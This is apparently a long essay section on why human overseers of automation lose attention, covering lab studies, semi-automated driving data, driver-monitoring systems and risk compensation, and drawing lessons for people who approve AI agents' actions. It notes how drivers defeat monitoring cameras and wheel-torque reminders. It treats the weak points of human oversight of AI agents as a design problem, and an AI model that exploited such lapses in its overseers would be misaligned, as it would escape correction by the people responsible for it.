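Putting someone at risk usually gives her a reason to perform well and also makes her anxious. Threat-of-shock experiments isolate the effect of the anxiety. Participants wear an electrode and learn that during some periods they may receive an unpleasant shock at any moment, however well they perform, and that during other periods they are safe. A change in performance under threat therefore comes from anxiety rather than from an incentive to avoid the shock.

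Oliver Robinson, Christian Grillon and colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health used this method with a test of sustained attention and response inhibition. Participants pressed a button for a frequent symbol and had to refrain when a rare one appeared. The monotony makes pressing automatic, so people often press when they should not. Participants made fewer of these errors under threat of shock.

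The task is somewhat like approving an AI agent's actions, where "yes" is nearly always right and the danger is saying it by reflex. Mild anxiety might help an overseer break that habit. But the symbols in the task were trivial to tell apart, and approval prompts are often harder to judge. If the overseer has to remember what the agent did several steps ago and work out what a command will delete, holding back gives her more time, but she still has to find the answer.

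Anxiety can make that kind of thinking harder. In other experiments from the same laboratory, threat of shock impaired working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind for a few seconds. On verbal tasks, the impairment appeared in the easier versions but not in the most difficult one, perhaps because a demanding task leaves less room for worry. Spatial working memory was impaired even when the task was difficult.

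The effect of danger on an overseer also depends on where the important information is. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses. At first this can help, because the overseer stops attending to irrelevant cues. With more arousal, or a task that needs many cues, she starts to miss relevant ones too.

In 1971, Gershon Weltman and colleagues showed that imagined danger can narrow attention. They shut people in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were making a simulated dive to 60 feet, although the pressure never changed. The participants became anxious. They did as well as people outside the chamber on a visual task in the centre of their view, but missed more of the lights that appeared at the edge.

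An anxious overseer might therefore do well if the failure appears where she is already looking. A driver who expects the car to drift may watch the lane markings closely and be slower to see a cyclist at the side. Someone supervising several systems is in a worse position, since fear about one could draw her attention away from the rest. This extrapolates from simple laboratory tasks, but it suggests that average performance on the task people are worried about could overstate how much danger helps.

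### Money, average performance and decline

Money gives people an incentive with much less fear. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2023 on five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. They found that overreliance depended on the effort and benefits of checking, including how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow and how much a participant could earn. This fits the checking model and counts against the idea that people follow wrong advice only because they cannot help it.

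McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, varied money and stress in the same experiment. They induced stress with the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. Participants then learned a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one much more reliable than the other. Both money and stress changed how people relied on the more reliable partner, and money had the stronger effect. Neither had much, if any, effect on reliance on the less reliable one.

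Participants took longer to reject advice than to accept it, especially advice from the reliable partner. They were slowest when they were both stressed and paid, which McGuire and Bernkopf interpret as a sign of more deliberate thinking. If so, an overseer with a lot at stake may think harder before she overrules a system that is usually right. That could be a drawback if she has only a second or two to stop it.

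All these results concern average performance. An overseer who starts at a higher level may still decline just as fast, and on a long watch the decline could matter more. Michael Esterman, Joseph DeGutis and colleagues distinguished average performance from decline in experiments on sustained attention. They had found earlier that rewarding and penalizing people throughout a task improved their overall performance but did not change the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance over time.

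One explanation is that attention declines over time and money cannot restore it. Another is that the incentive weakens. If each error costs a few cents, a participant near the end has little left to lose, so she has less reason to concentrate than at the start.

A 2016 experiment gave participants $18 at the start of a ten-minute task in which they had to respond to most pictures but not to rare ones. In one version, each error cost them a small part of the money, and their performance declined as usual. In the other, they lost the entire $18 if they responded wrongly to one target near the end. Performance declined less in this version, particularly among people who had already done the one with small losses.

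A driver's risk resembles the single large loss, because an hour of safe driving doesn't reduce how badly a crash in the next minute could hurt her. An employee who loses a little of her bonus for each missed error is closer to the version with small losses, and she may have less reason to look as the bonus shrinks. But Esterman and colleagues' participants knew that the costly target was coming, and they had to wait only ten minutes for it. An overseer of a reliable system may wait for months without knowing whether a failure will come at all.

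## Why attention fades even when the overseer could be killed

When a system rarely fails, its overseer gains little from watching it. Suppose a partly automated car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would have to step in about once every ten months. The rest of the time, looking at the road only confirms that the car is driving well.

She also gets very little feedback on how well she is watching. If she reads a message for ten seconds and the car drives safely, she arrives just as she would have if she had looked ahead the whole time. Each harmless lapse makes the next one seem safer, and reading the message is immediately rewarding, so her attention gradually shifts to other things.

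If a driver hasn't been watching when the car makes a mistake, she must look up and work out what is around her before she can decide what to do and act. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), a blog post from Google's self-driving car project (now Waymo), cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. It also cites a government study in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. At 65 mph, a car travels 145 to 230 metres in five to eight seconds and nearly 500 metres in 17.

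The risk of death gives the driver a reason to resist all this, but it doesn't show her when her attention has slipped.

### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

The classic laboratory evidence comes from two experiments on a desktop flight simulator, with 40 people in all, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges for faults.

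Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues at the same laboratory had described the design a year earlier, for 24 adults, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. The software corrected most of them, and participants had ten seconds to notice each of the others and press a key. For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, with 14 of the 16 faults corrected in every block for some and nine for the rest. For the other half, the number corrected alternated between 14 and nine.

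The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, people whose software varied caught more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while people with unchanging software caught about a third on average. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the group with unchanging software improved but still did worse than the other group.

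When the software's reliability stayed constant, people who had to catch seven faults every ten minutes did not do significantly better than people who had to catch two, so a shortage of failures cannot be the whole explanation. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see the same behaviour form a view of the system early and stop revising it. Both versions of the software were far less reliable than a modern car, though, and failures that come months apart may have other effects.

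In the other 1993 experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. The failures were evidently visible, and participants in the main experiment missed them because they were attending to something else. The experimenters encouraged this by telling participants to focus on steering and fuel, though they also told them to supervise the software because it was imperfect. A missed fault had no penalty and corrected itself after ten seconds, so participants may have been right to look mostly elsewhere.

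Watching without acting is hard work, even for a driver in a partly automated car who officially has no other task. In 40-minute simulated drives with nothing else to do, drivers detected fewer hazards as time went on and reported a high workload. A real driver can also turn to a second task whenever she wants.

### Experts, training and rare targets

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. They found that both experts and novices show it, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. These findings give little support to the common remedy of telling people to stay alert.

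When something is rare, people can be more likely to miss it, even if they have no second task. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a task similar to airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did, partly because they gave up searching sooner.

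Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff replied in 2007 that many of these misses happen because people press "no" out of habit, then realize their mistake a moment later. When they let participants correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. This is encouraging when an overseer can undo a mistaken approval, but less so when the agent has already deleted something permanently.

In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe mixed test mammograms into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test mammograms. When radiologists read the same cases in a separate session in which half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They did worse in the clinic, where a missed cancer could harm a patient and lead to a lawsuit. A busy clinic differs from a test session in other ways too, but the higher stakes were evidently not enough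 to make up for those differences and the rarity of cancer.

### Getting used to the machine behind you

Road workers often have heavy vehicles moving behind them, so they have a strong reason to look over their shoulders. *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment* (Kim, Anderson and Ahn, 2021) tested whether people keep doing so. In the study, 32 construction and engineering students used a real broom to clear debris from a virtual road. A sweeping machine repeatedly drove up behind them, beeping, and backed away when it got close, while an eye tracker recorded when they looked back at it. The experimenters had shown all the students a safety video and told them to pay attention to approaching equipment.

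The students let the machine come closer and closer before they looked. On a scale from each student's shortest checking distance to their longest, the average fell by about 2% of the scale per minute, or nearly half the scale over a full 20-minute session. A student who ignored the machine more than 11 times triggered a simulated accident, in which the machine kept coming until it hit her or she got out of the way. A truck could also reverse into her lane. Twenty-four of the 32 students had an accident.

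Most of these students said afterwards that the machines had seemed to move normally and pose no threat, which had been true until then. They may have checked less because they had habituated and the danger felt weaker, or because they reasonably inferred that a machine that had always stopped would stop again. Kim and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they recorded where people looked, not how afraid they were. On Hösterey's virtual ramp, people 70 metres up kept checking for longer. Checking was part of their job, whereas the students with brooms had to interrupt their work to check.

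The students came back a week later. Those who had an accident in the first session now checked on 70% of the machine's approaches, up from 38%. The eight who had avoided one went from 71% to 78%, which could easily be chance. A frightening failure seems to restore attention for at least a week, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the accidents happened mainly to people who had checked very little, and extreme scores tend to move closer to the average the next time anyway. Ten of the 24 had another accident in the second session.

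J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey found a similar benefit in 2008 when no danger was involved. People who experienced real failures of an automated aid during training later checked it more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail. Experiencing a failure may therefore matter more than fearing one, and a driver whose car has never failed has learned from neither.

### Google's commuting employees

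In the autumn of 2012, Google lent employees Lexus cars that could drive themselves in a single freeway lane, for use on their commutes. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said that 140 employees volunteered (Fortune, 2016). They promised in writing to pay attention 100% of the time and knew a camera was filming them. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* adds that anyone who broke the rules stood to lose the car. The volunteers therefore risked injury, the loss of the car and perhaps embarrassment at work.

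One Google test user turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) describes videos of others napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. According to Arkansas Online (2017), two former Google engineers said people had climbed out of an open window, but a company spokesman disputed their account.

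John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, called the findings "pretty scary" and said drivers struggled to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". A couple of days after the nap, the company dropped features that relied on a driver to take control and began to develop only cars that need no driver. Waymo explained that people trust technology very quickly once they see it work, and that keeping a bored driver attentive is probably as hard as making a car drive itself.

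These are anecdotes from a company that now sells the alternative. They include no count of how many of the 140 people misbehaved and no comparison with how the same people behave in an ordinary car, where drivers also pick up their phones.

### Learning to silence the reminder

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers, made that comparison together with MIT's AgeLab. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies of volunteers who drove for about a month on real roads.

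In the first study, 29 people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and keeps its distance but requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. One drove before either update, one after a change to the steering, and one after a further change to the attention reminders. In all three groups, drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups did this more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group's behaviour stayed about the same, but those drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

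The study does not show that the new reminders caused that figure. The researchers had recruited only frequent highway drivers for the third group, and Ian Reagan, who led the study, said they could not be sure that the software explained any differences. Drivers also choose when to switch on Pilot Assist. If they prefer easy stretches of road, they might have been more distracted there even without it.

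In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 with Tesla's basic system, Autopilot. At the time, the car measured their attention only by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. In a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough.

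Drivers usually responded to the warnings within about three seconds. In 72 cases they were too slow and the warnings escalated. In 16 of these, the car locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. A single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so average behaviour can hide one very poor overseer.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile and escalations 64% less frequent. Around the time of a reminder, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more than before, so the drop in escalations didn't mean they were more attentive. They also let go of the wheel sooner once the alerts stopped. They had learned the timing of the reminders and could keep up their distractions with a quick nudge of the wheel in between. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers who learn that paying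 attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do that.

Fourteen people are too few to show how common this is, and neither study measured crashes. But any of the 43 drivers could have died in a crash, and as groups they still moved their attention away from the road.

### How long the hazard had been visible

Crash records show what can happen when such a lapse coincides with a failure. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before the impact.

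| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver would have had at least five seconds to react. But in 82% of the 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. The drivers had still passed Autopilot's own test of attention.

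The other 50 crashes in the table may be more worrying for the design of oversight, because the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. A driver who looked up as soon as it appeared but needed the five to eight seconds that Virginia Tech measured would have been too late. An alert at the moment of danger would have done little good, since only someone who was already watching could have avoided these crashes or made them less severe.

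In another 55 crashes, the driver had apparently turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering without realizing it, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot resisted the driver's adjustments and then switched its steering off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

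NHTSA's crash data show that a driver can miss a hazard for ten seconds even when it could kill her, but they don't show how often drivers fail as overseers. NHTSA started from crashes, so its figures leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. The data also include no comparison group of drivers who were safe from harm, so they can't show whether people would have watched even less if their own lives had not been at risk.

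Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen its checks on drivers' attention. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and opened another into whether the remedy worked.

### Monitoring the driver in 2026

Tesla now sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes and obeys traffic signals but still requires an attentive driver. A cabin camera tracks the driver's eyes. According to Electrek, a driver who looks at a phone for too long gets a warning, the system can then switch off and record a "strike", and five strikes lead to a suspension.

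Tesla has relaxed these checks since the recall. In 2025 it made the camera less sensitive to brief glances away, a change that a Tesla vice president called "much needed", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. That December, someone asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, whether drivers could text while using the newest version. He answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

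In *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, Rogelberg (2025) asked Alexandra Mueller, who led the IIHS study of Tesla drivers, about letting drivers text. She objected that earlier safety assessments no longer apply if drivers stop doing what those assessments assumed they would do. Texting at the wheel was also still illegal in almost every American state.

Some owners have gone further than texting. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes videos of drivers sleeping, working on a laptop and playing games, including one who boasted that he had beaten the eye-tracking camera. NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026). In November, police in Ottawa stopped a driver whose eyes were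 closed and hands were off the wheel. The driver faced a charge of 490 Canadian dollars. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) notes that sunglasses or a piece of paper can defeat the camera.

A few dozen videos are weak evidence of how people use millions of cars, especially since people post what will attract viewers. But the videos suggest a cause other than fading attention. Someone who covers the camera has decided that the car doesn't need her, and a better reminder will not change her mind.

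Other drivers may want to supervise but find it hard and intervene too late. Tesla has advertised its self-driving system with a 93-year-old woman who uses it to visit her family. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a trial lawyer who points out that people with slow reactions or poor vision are a weak backup for the software.

Tesla is not the only carmaker with monitoring problems. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es that happened eight days apart in 2024. Both cars were in Ford's BlueCruise mode, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and both hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. Three people died. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away,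 and the monitoring system did not detect glances away from the road.

One driver was drunk and using a phone, so that crash reveals little about ordinary inattention, but the monitoring has a more general weakness. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that investigators found such systems can't distinguish a driver who is looking at the road from one holding a phone up in front of her face. The cameras check where the eyes point, which is a better sign of attention than a hand on the wheel, but a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it.

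The United States has no binding standard for how closely a partly automated car must monitor its driver, and the NTSB has called for federal performance standards and better detection of distraction. European Union law has required a distraction warning in new car models since July 2024 and in all newly registered cars since July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn the driver once she has looked down for about three and a half seconds, for example at a phone in her lap. At 65 mph, she would travel about 100 metres in that time.

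### Whether supervised cars could still crash less

Defenders of these systems can accept most of this evidence and reply that inattentive drivers in partly automated cars may still crash less than attentive drivers in ordinary ones. For example, suppose a car on its own would crash once every 10,000 miles and its driver prevents 98% of those crashes, leaving one every 500,000 miles. If the car becomes ten times safer and the driver's attention slips until she prevents only 90%, there is one crash every million miles. Crashes become more frequent than before only if she prevents fewer than 80%.

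Crash statistics have not settled whether drivers' attention falls faster than the automation improves. In 2017 NHTSA calculated that Tesla's crash rate had dropped by 40% after the company introduced Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot (BuzzFeed News, *Tesla Cleared In Fatal Autopilot Crash Investigation*). Two years later, the statistician Randy Whitfield showed that mileage data were missing or incomplete for most of the cars in that calculation.

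Tesla publishes its own crash rates, usually as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device went off. NHTSA points out that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag, and that Tesla doesn't hear about every crash, because a car needs a working antenna and a mobile signal to report one. Drivers also use these systems more on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organization found little evidence that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking.

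Drivers don't have to supervise automatic braking, so a fair comparison would use cars that all have it, some with automated steering and some without, with similar drivers on similar roads. Tesla could arrange this quite easily, because it already gives owners free 30-day trials of Full Self-Driving. If it offered the trial to randomly chosen owners and delayed it for others, researchers could compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not the system was on. That would include crashes just after a driver took over, and any caused by drivers growing careless or out of practice.

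The trial would have to be large. Osmonbekov's comparison for Tesla's robotaxis implies that American drivers crash about once every 460,000 miles. If people drive 1,000 miles a month, a one-month trial would need about 160,000 cars in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% drop in crashes. If owners used the system for only half their miles, the overall drop would be 10%, and each group would need nearly 700,000 cars. NHTSA's current investigation of Full Self-Driving covers 3.2 million cars, so there are enough on American roads for a trial of either size.

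## How safeguards change the risks overseers accept

A safeguard can make an overseer less careful as soon as she knows about it, before the system has any record of success. Suppose a developer learns that every file her AI agent can access has a backup. A wrong deletion would now take her an hour to fix instead of a month, so she may only skim the agent's commands. Most research on this effect, called risk compensation, comes from road traffic, where brakes, seat belts and helmets protect people who are already in danger.

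Researchers disagree about how much of a safeguard's benefit people give up by taking more risks. Many think people lose part of it. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the entire benefit of new car-safety rules. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people adjust their behaviour until the danger they feel matches a target level of risk, so no safeguard helps for long unless it changes that target.

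A made-up example shows how these claims differ. Each year 100 drivers and 20 pedestrians die in crashes. A new device halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash but does nothing for pedestrians, and drivers may respond by driving more dangerously.

| Drivers' response | Change in crashes | Drivers killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device yet | none | 100 | 20 | 120 |
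| They drive as before | none | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| They offset part of the benefit | +20% | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| They offset all of it | +71% | 86 | 34 | 120 |
| They return to their own old risk | +100% | 100 | 40 | 140 |

With a full offset, total deaths return to 120, but drivers are safer than before and pedestrians are worse off. The device also lowers drivers' exposure, since their share of the deaths falls from 83% to 71%.

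The checking model predicts that an overseer who gains a safeguard will return to her old level of risk, as long as checking is still worth her time. If a backup halves her loss from each harmful action, she shortens her checks until she misses twice as many, and her expected loss stays the same. It is rational for her to trade the extra safety for seven seconds of her time. But the expected loss doubles for anyone whose data the backup doesn't cover.

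### Peltzman's death rates and Wilde's thermostat

*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviewed the evidence on both theories. Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He projected how many people would have died without the rules of the mid-1960s, which required seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Actual deaths were no lower than his projection. He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents that damaged only property had increased.

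Peltzman's conclusion depends heavily on the projection. Crandall and Graham redid the analysis in 1984 with data up to 1981 and accounted for more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs that the rules had led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. This result is compatible with Peltzman's theory, which predicts that drivers will give up some safety, but not how much.

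Wilde's more specific theory is that people have a target level of risk, which the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares to the setting on a thermostat. A slow heater makes the temperature of a house fluctuate, but only a new setting changes the long-run average. The usual example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier level within about a year.

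Sweden's experience shows that people drive more carefully when they feel endangered. It is weaker evidence that they have a fixed target level of risk, because almost any other theory would also predict that drivers would relax once the new arrangement proved no more dangerous than the old one. Vrolix notes that Wilde did not explain how to measure the target. Without a separate measurement, whenever a safeguard succeeds, a defender of the theory can say that it must have changed the target.

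### Belts and brakes

Seat-belt laws are a better test, because they took effect on known dates. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain's law took effect in January 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes.

Evans and Graham studied all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987. Belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%, as engineers had predicted, so they rejected Wilde's theory. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Compensation probably doesn't explain all of that increase. If such a law persuaded one driver in five to buckle up, those drivers would have had to become over 40% more dangerous to pedestrians to cause the 8.7% rise.

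Experiments can compare how the same people drive with and without a seat belt. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts round a track, and those who drove first without a belt sped up after putting one on. On a 105 km motorway route in the Netherlands, Janssen found that drivers who normally went without a belt drove faster when he made them wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers still drove faster and were more inclined to follow other cars closely. But Vrolix selected most of her belt studies because they supported risk compensation, so together they probably make it look more common than it is.

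The strongest case that people can cancel a safeguard's whole benefit by taking more risks comes from anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial that randomly assigned some Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes, so reckless drivers could not choose the better brakes. From 1981 to 1983, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

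Vrolix reports that Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster, cornered more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately than those without. In a further year of accident records, the two groups had about the same number of accidents, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more on slippery roads.

The trial is good evidence that the brakes changed how people drove, but weaker evidence that this change cancelled the brakes' entire safety benefit, because one company has too few accidents to distinguish no benefit from a small one. Taxi drivers may also compensate more than most people, since they quickly learn what their brakes can do and can earn more by driving faster. In Oslo, taxis with anti-lock brakes drove 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them, although this comparison was not randomized.

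Accident totals can also hide effects unrelated to recklessness. In data from five American states, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because the driver behind couldn't stop as quickly. On dry roads they were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead, which looks more like compensation. TRL, a British transport research organization, found more accidents among older men and women with anti-lock brakes and suggested that younger men might be physically better able to use them.

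### A helmet and a virtual balloon

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether protective equipment makes people bolder even when it cannot protect them. They told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study. Some wore the fake eye tracker on a bicycle helmet, and the rest wore it on a baseball cap. Participants then inflated a balloon on a screen, earning imaginary money with each pump and losing it if the balloon burst.

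On balloons that did not burst, people in helmets pumped an average of 40 times, compared with 31 for people in caps (d = 0.59). If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random person in a helmet would pump more than a random person in a cap about 66% of the time. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people think of safety without realizing it.

The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *Study blames bicycle helmets for risk compensation* (2016) disputed the result on behalf of helmet advocates. Nobody in the experiment could get hurt, and a person who gambles with imaginary money may still be careful in traffic. Gamble and Walker had themselves written that the effect needed to be replicated in real settings, and they discussed a field experiment that suggested the opposite.

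In that experiment, *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (2011), Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg had 35 volunteers cycle downhill with and without a helmet. Regular helmet users rode more slowly without one, but the others did not speed up when they put one on. Gamble and Walker replied that their own participants never compared the two conditions and did not know they were wearing safety equipment, so a different mechanism might explain their result. That could be right, but it makes their result less relevant to an overseer who knows about her safeguard. Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues ran a later Norwegian experiment, *Still no risk compensation for bicycle helmets* (2016), which agreed with the earlier field result.

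Another often-cited study recorded cyclists in Bordeaux, where men with helmets rode at 19.2 km/h and men without at 16.8. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* that nobody had measured how fast these men rode before the study. Faster riders may have been more likely to accept a free helmet, or men may have worn one mainly on longer, faster trips. Fifteen of the 20 publications that cited the study had used it as evidence of risk compensation, a mistake two of the critics admitted making themselves.

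### Backups, undo buttons and second monitors

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund said that people may "use up" extra safety by taking more risks. He proposed that this is more likely when people notice the safeguard, when it affects them (for example, by making them feel safer or making the task easier), when they have something to gain from behaving differently, and when they are free to do so.

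An overseer of an AI agent usually has a reason to compensate for a safeguard by reading less closely, since that saves time, and she is free to do so because nobody controls how closely she reads. How much she compensates should then depend mainly on whether she notices the safeguard and feels safer. A backup she bought after losing a week's work might change her behaviour, but one that runs every night without notifying her probably won't.

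An undo button is harder for the overseer to ignore, because she sees it next to every action and sees it work each time she presses it. Suppose that without the button she misses 50 of every 1,000 harmful actions, including five that no button could reverse, such as sending a private file to a stranger. With the button she reads less carefully and misses 200, but later undoes 180 of them. Lasting harm falls from 50 cases to 20, but the worst cases, those that can't be reversed, quadruple from five to 20.

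An overseer may be tempted to leave the work to a second monitor, whether a colleague or another program. If two people each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, only 1% get past both. If each relaxes because the other is there and misses 30%, 9% get past both, almost as many as one attentive person would miss alone. An organization could limit this by requiring each to record a judgment before seeing the other's. That requirement takes away some of the freedom in Hedlund's fourth condition.

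Vrolix also describes evidence that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that make accidents less severe. A driver notices better brakes whenever she slows down, but she gets no feedback from an airbag until she crashes. By that reasoning, an overseer should compensate less for a backup than for a second monitor. An undo button also makes errors less severe, but she should compensate for it more than that would suggest because she uses it so often.

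### Speeding with adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen speed and slows the car when it gets too close to the one ahead. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues lent 40 Boston-area drivers a Volvo or a Range Rover for about four weeks (*Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, 2022). The drivers were 95% likely to be over the speed limit with adaptive cruise control on and 77% likely when driving manually. Adding automatic lane centering made almost no further difference.

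IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) adds that where the limit was 55 mph, speeding drivers exceeded it by about 1 mph more with the systems on. By a common formula, that would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10% if nothing else changed. But the systems also tend to keep a longer distance from the car ahead than human drivers do, which may lower the risk. If they otherwise prevented a fifth of fatal crashes, the net reduction would still be 12% after accounting for the extra speed.

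These drivers sped even though they could be hurt. They may have felt that the car's quick reactions made a higher speed safe. But the cars also let them change the set speed in steps of 5 mph, so someone who would have driven at 58 mph may have chosen 60 for convenience. The study didn't separate these explanations. If partial automation prevents as few crashes as the later research on BMW and Nissan cars suggests, it added little safety to offset the speeding, which is then mostly a new risk.

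### Why workers disable the guards on their own machines

Guards on industrial machines keep workers away from moving parts, for example with a door that stops the machine when someone opens it. A worker who disables one puts her own hands in danger. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) is a study of how often this happens, conducted for the German accident insurers. The researchers surveyed 940 people, about two thirds of them inspectors or workplace safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers had disabled 37% of protective devices at least temporarily. The researchers also documented 202 cases in metalworking firms, where possible with the operator's help.

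About a quarter of the operators said that disabling the guard made their work faster or more productive. Others wanted to see the workpiece better, or to clear faults and set up the machine more quickly. More than 9% said the job required disabling the guard. This was sometimes true. For roughly 30–40% of the machines on which workers had disabled a guard for setup or automatic running, there was no safe way to do the task with the guard in place.

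Disabling a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and workers could quickly restore it in nine cases out of ten, for instance before an inspection. Firms tolerated the practice in nearly 60% of cases, and 14% of operators said their employer expected it. When workers had disabled a guard for one task, they left it disabled while the machine ran automatically more than two thirds of the time, although they often had less to gain from it then.

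Inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.5. Only 7% of operators felt unsafe at the machine. Apfeld and colleagues explain that after a thousand uneventful repetitions, people conclude that nothing ever happens. Yet 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents had occurred on the 202 machines, though not necessarily because of the missing guards.

This fits Wilde's theory poorly. If the workers had wanted to restore a target level of risk, they should have felt the extra danger, but most did not. They disabled the guards to get the work done, even though their own hands were at risk. The survey cannot show whether they would have disabled more guards if someone else's hands had been at risk. Developers who switch off approval prompts face a similar trade-off between protection and speed.

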